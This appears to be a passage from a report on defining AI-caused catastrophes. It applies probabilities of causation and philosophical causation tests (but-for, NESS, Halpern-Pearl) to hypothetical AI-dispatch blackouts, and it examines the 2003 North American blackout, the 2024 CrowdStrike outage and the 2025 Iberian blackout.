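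Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the factor would have produced the harm in a case where both were absent. In this example it is 0.2%. An AI system can therefore be the likely reason for a blackout that has happened and still be very unlikely to cause one in any particular region next year.

When the relative risk, p1/p0, is above two, the probability of necessity is above one half. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a relative risk above two as a criterion for legal responsibility. If the comparison between the groups is fair, this criterion is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, because the probability of necessity can exceed one half even when the relative risk is lower.

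The formula also shows why a moving baseline is a problem. Suppose ten successive models each raise the yearly risk of some disaster by the same proportion, together tripling it from 0.1% to 0.3%. Each model raises the risk by about 12% compared with its predecessor, which gives a probability of necessity of about 10%, so each developer could truthfully report that its model made little difference. Compared with the world before any of the models, the probability is 67%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk climbs undetected.

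### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula is exact only under two assumptions. Exogeneity, or no confounding, means that cases with and without AI would have had the same risk if treated alike. Monotonicity means that the AI system never prevents a harm that would have happened without it.

Monotonicity is hard to believe of AI, because companies often install it to prevent accidents. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl show that the two risks determine only a range:

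max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The range for the blackout figures is two thirds to one. Suppose region 1 is the only one of the thousand regions that would have had a blackout without AI. If AI leads to blackouts in regions 1, 2 and 3, it is necessary for two of the three. If it prevents the blackout in region 1 but leads to blackouts in regions 2, 3 and 4, it is necessary for all three. Both cases produce the same statistics, one blackout per thousand regions without AI and three with it.

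The range is useless when AI makes the grid safer overall. In the earlier case, there were three blackouts a decade under human dispatchers and one under the AI system, so the yearly risks are about 30% and 10%, and the probability of necessity could be anything from zero to one. Comparing accident rates cannot show whether humans would have avoided the one blackout that happened under the AI system, but evidence about that evening might.

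Exogeneity fails when the companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't. If the grids most in need of help adopt AI dispatch first, their risk without it might have been 0.2%, not the 0.1% seen at other companies, and the probability of necessity falls from two thirds to one third. If the best-run grids adopt it first and their risk without it would have been 0.05%, the probability of necessity rises to five sixths. These figures still assume that AI never prevents a blackout.

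An invented lawsuit in Tian and Pearl shows how far confounding can distort the result. A man has died after choosing to take a painkiller, and the court has two sets of figures. In a trial that assigned patients to take the drug or not, 16 in 1,000 died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. The simple formula gives a probability of necessity of 0.125, which suggests the drug was probably not to blame. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users died and 28 in 1,000 non-users died, which makes the drug look protective.

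Together, the figures show that the drug was certainly necessary for the death. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug. The users looked so healthy because the most seriously ill patients had avoided the drug.

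The calculation needs neither assumption. The lower bound is the overall death rate minus the death rate if nobody took the drug, all divided by the share of all patients who both took it and died. Here that is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. The upper bound is the survival rate if nobody took the drug minus the share of all patients who avoided it and survived, all divided by the same denominator and capped at 1 because it is a probability. The formula gives 500 before the cap, so the upper bound is also 1.

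Without assumptions, the trial alone or the records of patients' own choices alone would leave the probability of necessity anywhere between zero and one, so both are needed. This limits what AI companies can learn from trials that measure how much a chatbot helps people with a dangerous task, since the people in a trial did not choose to attack anyone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from these bounds and shows that partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can narrow them.

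### The same calculation for heatwaves

Climate scientists have applied the formula to extreme weather for about two decades. They run a climate model many times with greenhouse gas emissions and many times without them, count how often a given heatwave or flood occurs in each set, and calculate 1 − p0/p1. They call the result the fraction of attributable risk. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues showed in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015) that this fraction equals the probability of necessity if exogeneity and monotonicity hold.

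Both assumptions are easier to defend for the climate than for AI. The modellers set the emissions themselves, so the simulated weather can't influence them. And for a broad class of events, Hannart and colleagues consider it physically unrealistic that emissions would prevent an event they generally make more common. AI has no equivalent of the climate model, so nobody can rerun a decade of the electricity industry without AI dispatch. A grid company's circumstances also help determine whether it buys the software.

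Their example is the European heatwave of 2003, when the summer was more than 1.6°C warmer than average. They took the yearly chance of such a summer to be 1 in 125 with human emissions and 1 in 1,250 without them. That makes the probability of necessity 0.9 and the probability of sufficiency 0.0072, so the emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave and almost certainly not sufficient. The 0.9 is only illustrative, because the underlying study gave wide, overlapping ranges of once in 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and once in 350 to 2,500 years without them.

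Hannart and colleagues use the result to answer a common objection, that weather events have many causes and so no single event can be attributed to emissions. The objection requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which they consider far too strict. For the same reason, they think scientists are often too cautious when they say that emissions did not cause a particular heatwave and only made such heatwaves more likely. If the probability of necessity is 0.9, emissions very probably did cause the heatwave, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. The same argument applies to AI. If software tripled the odds of a blackout and the blackout happened, it is a poor defence to say that the software only raised the odds.

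In climate research too, the answer has depended on how the event was described. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one study concluded that it was "mainly natural in origin", and another found an 80% probability that the July heat record would not have occurred without the warming since 1980. *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) argued that the two findings were compatible, because natural variation accounted for most of the heatwave's size, while climate change accounted for most of the increase in the chance of such an event. Similarly, in the payment outage, the storm accounts for most of the $1.2 billion in damage ($0.7 billion), but without the AI system the damage would not have reached $1 billion.

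The height of the threshold also matters. When Hannart and colleagues raised the temperature that counts as a heatwave, the probability of necessity rose and the probability of sufficiency fell, because warming multiplies the odds of extreme summers far more than those of mildly hot ones. Whether AI has a similar effect on accidents is an open question. Bales suggests that AI might fail less often than people but bring down a whole connected system when it does. If so, AI could be an unlikely cause of small blackouts but a very likely cause of the largest.

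More recent climate work still uses the same quantity. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) calls it the attribution ratio and favours it partly because it covers extreme events that human activity makes rarer. For those events the formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a probability. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) extends the approach from single events to long-term changes in the climate.

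The verdict can also depend on the period studied. Hannart and colleagues repeated their calculation for at least one such heatwave during the 200 years of the industrial era. Assuming for simplicity that the yearly risks had stayed constant, the chance was about one in seven without emissions and four in five with them. The probability of necessity fell slightly, to about 0.8, and the probability of sufficiency rose from under 0.01 to about 0.8.

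For AI, a similar change of period can almost erase the effect. If 300 regions use AI dispatch for ten years, with the same yearly risks of 0.3% with AI and 0.1% without, the expected number of major blackouts is about nine, compared with three without AI. For any one of the nine, the probability of necessity is two thirds. But the chance of at least one blackout somewhere in the decade is 95% even without AI, and over 99.9% with it. The probability of necessity for the event "at least one major blackout this decade" is therefore only about 5%.

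## When does the necessity test give the wrong answer?

Even with an agreed baseline, the but-for test makes two kinds of error. It counts as causes some factors that nobody would call causes, because the catastrophe could not have happened without them. It can also rule out an AI system that plainly did the damage, because something else would have done the same damage if the system had not.

### Everything that had to be there

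A blackout caused by an AI dispatch system has many other necessary causes, including the building of the grid, the electricity that runs the system, the maker of its chips and the founding of the grid company. This alone is not a problem, because a definition of an AI-caused catastrophe only has to classify the AI system. But an AI system can be necessary in the same uninteresting way. Suppose a delivery driver follows an AI route planner down a road beside a substation, has a heart attack and crashes into a transformer. With a paper map he would have taken another road, and the blackout would not have happened. The route planner passes the but-for test, yet hardly anyone would call the blackout AI-caused.

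The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that no principled line separates causes from background conditions. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes his view that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". The philosopher David Lewis called singling out some causes over others "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about the principles behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people use the word "cause" for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict or produce an outcome needs Mill's full set, while someone explaining a past event selects the conditions that best account for it. An investigator explaining a blackout therefore needs some way to select among its conditions.

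Hart and Honoré thought that people single out abnormal events and deliberate human acts as causes. Oxygen is a condition of a house fire, but it could be the cause of a fire in a factory process that normally excludes it. On this view, the driver's heart attack caused the blackout at the substation, and the route planner was a background condition. In version C of the earlier blackout, the saboteur's deliberate act would be the cause, and the chatbot that polished his email would be a condition.

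Experiments support the idea that normality matters. In one that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people's average rating was 5.2 for the claim that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 for the claim that the assistant did, although the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone.

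To check whether people were only blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophy professors or holders of philosophy doctorates, stories with a broken rule and nobody to blame. In one, a machine short-circuits only if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together, and the red wire is not supposed to touch it. The red wire scored 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. In another, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist approves it properly, and the patient recovers. The doctor's decision scored 3.9, just below the midpoint, and the pharmacist's scored 2.5. People did not quite agree that the doctor caused the recovery, but they rejected that claim less firmly than the claim that the pharmacist did. The philosophers showed the same pattern.

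Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful, because the abnormal factor is usually the best one to change. Moving the red wire restores the machine to its design, while moving the black one might break something else. But they cite an experiment that weighs against Hart and Honoré's claim that the distinction is often a matter of fact. In it, opponents and supporters of abortion rights reached different causal judgements about acts intended to kill a fetus.

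Normality is also a poor basis for a definition that has to last. In version A, many people would probably name the broken sensor as the cause because it malfunctioned, and they would be more likely to do so once every grid company used AI dispatch. The same blackout could then count as AI-caused in 2026 and as a sensor failure in 2040. As the technology spread, a normality rule could shrink AI's share of disasters, whereas counting every disaster that involved AI would inflate it.

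Like Mill, the legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, count every condition that contributed as a cause. They deal with background conditions separately, by limiting who is responsible. Under one of these limits, the harm must result from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. A route planner might be dangerous because it sends lorries over weak bridges, but a crash caused by a driver's heart attack falls outside that risk, because no route makes a heart attack more likely. This rule gives the right answer however common route planners are. But Wright and Puppe regard it as a rule about responsibility, not causation, so a definition that borrows it is no longer purely causal.

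### Three blackouts without a necessary AI agent

The opposite error arises when there is more than enough to cause the harm, or a replacement cause is waiting. Consider three blackouts.

In the two-agent case, each AI agent disconnects 600 megawatts (MW) of generation at the same moment, on a grid that collapses if it loses 500 MW. The collapse is overdetermined because either agent's action would have been enough to cause it alone.

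In the relay case, an AI agent opens a heavily loaded power line and the grid collapses. If the agent had not acted, a failing relay (a device that opens lines automatically when it detects a fault) would have opened the same line five seconds later and caused the same cascade. This is a case of pre-emption in which the backup cause, the relay, is not an AI system.

In the collective case, 1,000 small agents each switch off a battery that supplies 1 MW. The grid collapses if it loses 800 MW, so any 800 agents would have been enough. If any one agent had not acted, the other 999 would still have caused the blackout.

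No agent passes the but-for test in any of these cases, and each agent's probability of necessity is zero. Wright and Puppe say that such situations are not rare. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which a drone bombs what turns out to be a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The bombing was not necessary for the deaths, but it would be strange to say that the drone did no harm.

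Describing the harm more exactly can make the agent a necessary cause, but the same method can make anything a necessary cause. Without the agent, the relay would have started the blackout five seconds later, so the agent was necessary for the blackout that began at precisely six o'clock. Likewise, if a victim was wearing a hat, the hat was necessary for the death of a man in a hat. Wright and Puppe object that people who add such details have already decided which cause they want to pick out. The exact time also makes no difference under a definition based on deaths or damage, since the later blackout would have crossed the same threshold.

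### Lewis: chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the same comparison as the but-for test. To decide what would have happened without an agent's command, he imagines the possible world most like ours in which the agent never sent it. History stays the same until just before the command, a small violation of natural law prevents it, and the usual laws hold from then on. In the two-agent case, the other agent still acts in that world and the grid still collapses.

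Lewis also says that one event can cause another through a chain in which each event depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend on the first. Suppose the agent had first disabled the relay and then sent the command to open the line. The command depends on the agent having started its plan, and the blackout depends on the command because the relay is already disabled. The agent's plan therefore caused the blackout, even though the relay would have caused one if the agent had done nothing.

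The chain does not help in the relay case as described. The relay is ready to act until the line opens, so the blackout does not depend on the command. Once the line is open, the same overloads follow whether the agent or the relay opened it, and their timing differs by five seconds. Unless a five-second delay makes an overload a different event, no link in the chain depends on the agent.

Lewis radically revised his theory because of doubts about pre-emption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In the later version, causation is a matter of influence, meaning how much changes to one event would change another. If the agent had acted two seconds later, the blackout would have begun two seconds later, but if the relay had been due to fail two seconds later, nothing would have changed, so the agent is the cause. The drawback is that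 influence comes in degrees, and as Hitchcock and Knobe note, an event has to be compared with other candidate causes before it counts as a cause.

In the two-agent and collective cases, Lewis's 1973 theory implies that no single agent caused the blackout. Lewis was content to leave overdetermination unsettled because he thought people "lack firm naïve opinions" about it. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone firmly believes that each of the duplicate factors is a cause.

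### Mackie and Wright: parts of a sufficient set

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. In the two-agent case, a loss of 600 MW, high demand and low reserves are together sufficient for a collapse. One agent's cut is insufficient alone, because the grid would have survived it with low demand or ample reserves. It is non-redundant, because high demand and low reserves would not have caused a collapse by themselves. The combination is unnecessary, because the collapse would also have happened with the other agent's cut in place of this one. Both agents' cuts are INUS conditions, and so is each small agent's action in the collective case, as one of a set of 800.

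The relay case is harder because a failing relay on a heavily loaded line is usually enough to cause a blackout, so its failure looks like an INUS condition too. Mackie's answer was that we can describe in more detail how the real cause led to the effect. The agent sent the command, the line opened, its neighbours overloaded and the grid collapsed. We can't trace a similar sequence from the relay's failure to the collapse, because the line was already open.

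For particular events, however, Mackie required a cause to be necessary in the circumstances instead of relying on INUS. He would therefore say that the two cuts together caused the collapse, but that neither cut individually caused it. Wright and Puppe consider this illogical.

Their preferred test is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré devised it in 1959, and Wright named and extended it in 1985. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without that factor.

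In the two-agent case, the first agent's 600 MW cut, the high demand and the lack of reserves are together sufficient for the outcome. Without the cut, the other two conditions are not sufficient, so the first agent is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second agent is also a cause. Critics say that testing the first agent this way requires pretending the second cut never happened. Wright and Puppe reply that the investigator only leaves the second cut off the list of conditions, and still checks that it did not prevent any listed condition from being met.

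In the relay case, the agent's command belongs to a complete set. A set containing the relay would also need the line to be closed at five seconds past six, but the line was already open by then. In the collective case, any agent and any 799 others together account for 800 MW. That is sufficient and 799 MW would not be, so all 1,000 agents are causes. Wright and Puppe use the same reasoning for a vote that needed two supporters and got three.

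The main objection to Wright's test is that it looks formal but does not define "sufficient", as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out. The definition matters in cases of pre-emption. Suppose someone drinks a poison that is certain to kill within hours and is then beheaded. If "sufficient" means only that the poison guaranteed death, the poison was sufficient. Wright and Puppe answer that sufficiency also requires every step of the poisoning process to take place, and the beheading interrupted that process. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) argues that a formal definition needs causal models, which represent events as variables linked by equations. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) uses such models to state Wright's test precisely.

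NESS may also count too many things as causes, and its two defenders, Wright and Puppe, disagree on this point. Suppose one agent cuts 600 MW, another cuts 50 MW, and a loss of 500 MW is enough to cause a collapse. Wright would describe the large cut as "at least 450 MW", which is true, and the small cut is then needed to reach 500. Puppe objects that the large cut was enough on its own, so the small one was not a cause. On Wright's view, a chatbot that helped to remove 1 MW would be a cause of a collapse in which a saboteur removed 600 MW. Wright would deal with such trivial contributors outside the causal test, since courts usually excuse them.

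Wright and Puppe also concede that NESS may be too complicated to apply directly, especially when nobody knows the size of each contribution. Wright's simpler version treats any factor that was a consistent part of the process as a cause, even if there was more of it than the harm required. An investigator would then only need to show that an agent's cut was among the losses that brought the grid down.

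### Halpern and Pearl: hold some of the facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl model a situation with variables and equations, and apply a but-for test inside the model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the simplest version. Something is a cause of the harm if changing it would make the harm disappear while some other variables are held at the values they actually had, and if no smaller part of it would pass the same test.

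For the relay case, let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

A = the agent opens the line

F = the relay fails

R = the relay opens the line, which equals 1 only if F = 1 and A = 0

B = the blackout, which equals 1 if A = 1 or R = 1

The actual values are A = 1, F = 1, R = 0 and B = 1. If we hold R at 0, because the relay did not open the line, and set A to 0, then B = 0, so the agent is a cause. If we instead set F to 0, the agent has still opened the line and B stays at 1 whatever else we hold fixed, so the relay's failure is not a cause.

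In the two-agent case, the blackout happens if either agent makes its cut. Removing the first cut while the second stays in place changes nothing. Only removing both prevents the blackout, so the two cuts together are the cause and each is "part of a cause". The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, let the investigator suppose that the second agent did not act, so under them each agent is a cause in its own right.

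In the collective case, preventing the blackout requires removing 201 agents, which leaves 799. Every group of 201 agents is therefore a cause, and every agent belongs to such a group.

| Test | Two agents, 600 MW each | Agent acts before the relay | 1,000 agents, 800 enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither agent | Not the agent | No agent |
| Lewis, 1973 | Neither agent | Not the agent | No agent |
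| Mackie, for particular events | The two together | The agent | The group |
| NESS | Both agents | The agent | Every agent |
| Halpern, 2015 | The two together, each as part of the cause | The agent | Any 201 together, each agent as part of a cause |

A weakness of this approach is that the verdict depends on the model. If we leave out R and write only that the blackout happens if the agent acts or the relay fails, the model treats the agent and the relay identically. A modeller can also bias the result. In the two-agent case, suppose the modeller adds a variable for "only the second agent made a cut" and lets the blackout happen if the first agent acts or that variable is 1. Holding the variable at its actual value of 0 makes the first agent the sole cause, while the second is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this in a forest-fire example with the same structure, arguing that the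 choice of variables reflects what the modeller wants to know. That is a reasonable reply for a researcher, but it is less reassuring when the modeller works for one of the companies involved.

Beckers and colleagues reply that people can't properly argue about such choices until someone writes them down. In their example, an autonomous car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver, Bob. The car's standard procedure gives a driver ten seconds to take over, but the crash was eight seconds away. If the model contains only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, the manufacturer can say that the alternative was worse. Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer's defence fails. The equations don't settle who is right, but they show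 that the dispute, like the choice of a baseline, is about the alternatives to what the car did.

The Halpern–Pearl definitions can also count too many things as causes. Under the two earlier versions, if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, nobody who voted for B is a cause of A's victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, B's two voters become causes. The 2015 version avoids this result, but not every result like it. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of his survival, although without it there would have been no poison. Halpern avoids that verdict by bringing back judgements about what is normal, which also brings back one of the problems with the cause–condition distinction.

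Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a constraint that he thinks a theory of causation should satisfy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's 2015 version and tests its method on artificial examples of overdetermination and pre-emption.

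### Repairs that a definition could adopt

The simplest repair is to count the AI systems together. A definition could cover harm that would not have happened "but for the actions of one or more AI systems, taken together". Neither blackout would have happened without its agents, whether two or 1,000, so both count as AI-caused. This definition also covers the case, missed by Anthropic's 2023 wording, in which rival companies' models offer an attacker the same help. By contrast, the Manifold market that resolves to every organisation whose system was a "necessary contributor" to extinction would have no winner if 1,000 organisations had each run one of the agents.

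Wright and Puppe reject this kind of grouping as a test of causation, because anything becomes part of a necessary group if we group it with a real cause. If we added the unused forecast from version B to the two agents, the three together would still be necessary. This matters less for a definition of AI-caused catastrophe, because the verdict applies to AI as a whole, not to each member of the group. It does matter if someone uses the verdict against a particular developer, and NESS is better for that purpose. The group should include only the systems whose actions or output played a part in the event. If we removed every AI system in the world, we would change so much that almost any recent disaster might pass the test.

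Grouping doesn't help in the relay case, because the relay isn't AI, or in a case where a human saboteur who also cuts 600 MW replaces one of the two agents. For such cases, a definition could add NESS in plain words: an AI system also counts if its action completed a set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm, even if something else would have caused it anyway. Investigators could often apply this from a log of which breakers opened and when, without guessing what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

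Whether to add that clause depends on what the definition is for. A register of damage done by AI systems should include the relay case, but a forecast of how many extra catastrophes AI will bring should exclude it, because the region would have lost power five seconds later anyway. The but-for test therefore gives the right answer for the forecast.

A definition could exclude the route planner by borrowing the rule about risk and requiring the harm to result from a danger that the AI system's actions or errors created. That would also exclude an AI tool that was necessary only because it put someone in a particular place at a particular time. The rule is less precise than the but-for test. People will disagree about what counts as a danger of a given system, but their answers need not change just because the system has become common.

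## Which infrastructure failures involve AI only as background, or not at all?

In the blackouts described so far, AI's role was given. After a real failure, investigators have to work out from incomplete records whether the component that failed was an AI system and, separately, whether the harm would have happened without any AI. Published investigations of three large failures, from 2003, 2024 and 2025, show how the answers can differ. None of the failures was AI-caused, but ordinary software was probably necessary for the 2003 failure, and AI was running on every machine that crashed in 2024.

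### North America, 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. The operators did not know this, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The utility's computer staff later restarted the failed servers without checking with the control room that the alarms worked.

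Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, each while carrying less than its rated load. Neighbouring organisations telephoned about signs of trouble, but the operators had seen no alarms and discounted the calls. The current shifted to smaller lines, which failed in turn. At about 16:06 a protective relay on another major line responded to the heavy flow and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected the line. The failure then spread across the region within minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene.

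The alarm program checked readings against limits that people had set and displayed a message when a reading crossed one. Neither the program nor anything else in this chain of events was AI, so the blackout would have happened without AI. It is harder to say whether it would have happened without the faulty software.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. An hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the start of the rapid collapse, and cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour might have been enough. Working alarms would have told the operators about the first line at 15:05, but the operators might not have acted on the warning. One of the Task Force's four groups of causes was the utility's poor understanding of its own system, and operators who don't know how close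 the grid is to collapse may see every alarm and still hesitate to black out part of a city. The software fault was therefore probably, but not certainly, a necessary cause. The case for the overgrown trees is stronger, because the three lines were within their limits and would have stayed in service if someone had cut the trees back.

The other groups of causes were poor awareness of the grid's condition, poor tree trimming and poor diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. Grouping causes by failure of duty is a sensible way to organise recommendations, but it doesn't show which factors were necessary. The software fault is easy to miss here because it falls under poor awareness. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade-press summary, attributed the blackout to operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power (the component of alternating current that supports voltage), and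 its opening account didn't mention software.

In the 2003 blackout, the result of the but-for test may depend on whether we remove a program or only its failure. The regional coordinator used a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the grid from incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements. It gave no usable results for most of that afternoon, partly because an analyst who had corrected an error forgot to turn its automatic runs back on. If it had worked, the coordinator might have warned FirstEnergy in time, so its failure may have been necessary for the blackout. But the estimator itself was not necessary, because a coordinator that had never owned one would have been just as badly informed.

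The same distinction applies to an AI system that fails to detect a danger it was meant to detect. Compared with having no detector, the failure makes a difference only if people relied on the system and stopped looking for themselves. FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarms, and without an alarm program the utility would presumably have had someone watch the readings.

### Worldwide, 2024: an AI product with an ordinary bug

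The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to the sensor crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the company's account. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for rules that detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch, partly because the test rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so the sensor did not need the missing value to process them.

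On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a real value in the 21st position. The program that checked rules before release passed them because it was also built for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor had a list of only 20 values, so it read past the end into memory it should not have touched. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

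The affected machines had AI on them, and CrowdStrike's analysis opens by describing the sensor's "powerful on-sensor AI and machine learning models". But the update consisted of what the company calls behavioural heuristics, which it describes as separate from the AI. These are patterns its engineers write for the sensor to compare with activity on the machine. Neither the missing input nor the unchecked memory read depended on the models, so the machines would have crashed without the models. In this report's terms, the outage was AI-involved but not AI-caused.

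CrowdStrike had an interest in this conclusion because it sells the AI, but its account is specific enough to check. It includes an analysis of a crashed machine's memory, which expands on one Microsoft had already published. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

One could still argue that AI was necessary because customers may have chosen the product for its AI, in which case fewer machines would have had the sensor without it. But the crash did not result from any danger that the models created, so this argument fails under the same rule that excludes the route planner that sent a driver past a substation. AI is more closely linked to the crash through data collection, since rules of this kind also collect data, and CrowdStrike uses data from its sensors to improve its models. But the rules detect attacks too, so the company would have had a reason to send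 them anyway.

The most serious argument concerns what counts as the AI system. The sensor as a whole takes in data about activity on a computer and infers whether an attack is under way, which fits the OECD's definition. If the whole sensor is the AI system, the outage passes the but-for test, because the crash would not have happened without it, but if only the trained models count, the outage fails.

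The narrower reading is better for a definition of AI-caused harm. Any security product with code in the kernel can crash Windows by reading the wrong memory, whether or not it contains a trained model. If the whole product counted, adding an AI feature to a program would turn all its old bugs into AI failures. Manifold's $1 billion question avoids this by excluding traditional software bugs, but most other definitions don't address it.

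Careless summaries can also blur the line between AI as a cause and AI as background. Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike had enhanced its sensor with AI and machine learning in February 2024. According to CrowdStrike, the February addition was the rule template. Someone compiling a list of AI incidents from news summaries could easily include the outage because of Converge Digest's description.

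### Spain and Portugal, 2025: suspected sabotage, too little automation

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Spain took 16 hours to restore supply and Portugal 12, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate, led by two people from unaffected grid operators. They concluded that many factors had combined to cause the blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

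Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. Grid operators hold the voltage down by having power stations, and devices called shunt reactors, absorb reactive power. Spain also had little room for error because it allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

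Shortly after noon, power flows began to swing back and forth. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from heise online, attributes the first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, to the faulty control of an inverter, the device that connects a solar plant or similar generator to the grid. A second episode followed at 12:19. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

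Little was in place to stop the voltage from rising further. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the swings, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

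At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had opened, and the collapse was complete within another ten seconds.

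Systems that automatically disconnect customers during power shortages did operate, but they aren't designed to correct excess voltage. A Spanish government committee, whose report La Moncloa (the prime minister's office) published, thought they might have made matters worse by further reducing the load on the lines.

People suspected sabotage immediately. The next day José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's national criminal court, the Audiencia Nacional (2025), opened a terrorism inquiry. He wrote in his order that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility. Meanwhile, the Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack, according to a summary by the German university FAU (2025).

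The government committee examined records from control centres and power companies for the seven days before the blackout. It found security weaknesses but no sign that anyone had exploited them. Police also searched 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from the grid operator and found no mention of an intrusion, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*. Calama closed the case in January 2026 after finding no indication of sabotage. El Cronista called the closure definitive, but Ara's *Causes of the power outage* described it as a provisional dismissal, which under Spanish law allows the case to be reopened if new evidence appears.

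The evidence has gaps. Companies gave the committee information voluntarily, and some did not keep all their activity records in one place. ENTSO-E did not guarantee that the data it received from many providers were accurate or complete. But the case against sabotage rests on more than the failure to find intruders, because the experts could explain the rise in voltage and the chain of disconnections without sabotage.

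The experts' diagram of causes includes no AI system either. The Spanish committee does mention AI in its recommendations, as a possible defence against attackers. Machine learning may well have been used to forecast demand or solar output that day, as it is on many grids, but the diagram doesn't include a forecasting error. On the published evidence, no AI system failed, and the blackout would have happened without AI. This conclusion is a little weaker than the one about sabotage, because the committee's digital specialists were looking for intruders and malicious code, not for trained models in the control software of individual plants.

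If anything, the grid had too little automation. heise online reports that the experts want automatic controls to replace manual interventions, because people could not act within seconds. The lack of automatic switching is therefore a plausible necessary cause, but that does not make the blackout AI-caused. The remedy does not require AI either, since a simple controller that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set limit would be enough.

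### Where automation becomes AI

In all three failures, machines acted without human approval. The relay in Ohio is the most striking case because it made the kind of mistake people fear from AI. It classified an overload as a short circuit and disconnected a major line, with no human check. But it was only applying a fixed rule to measurements of current and voltage, so a mistake's resemblance to an AI error is a poor guide to whether AI made it.

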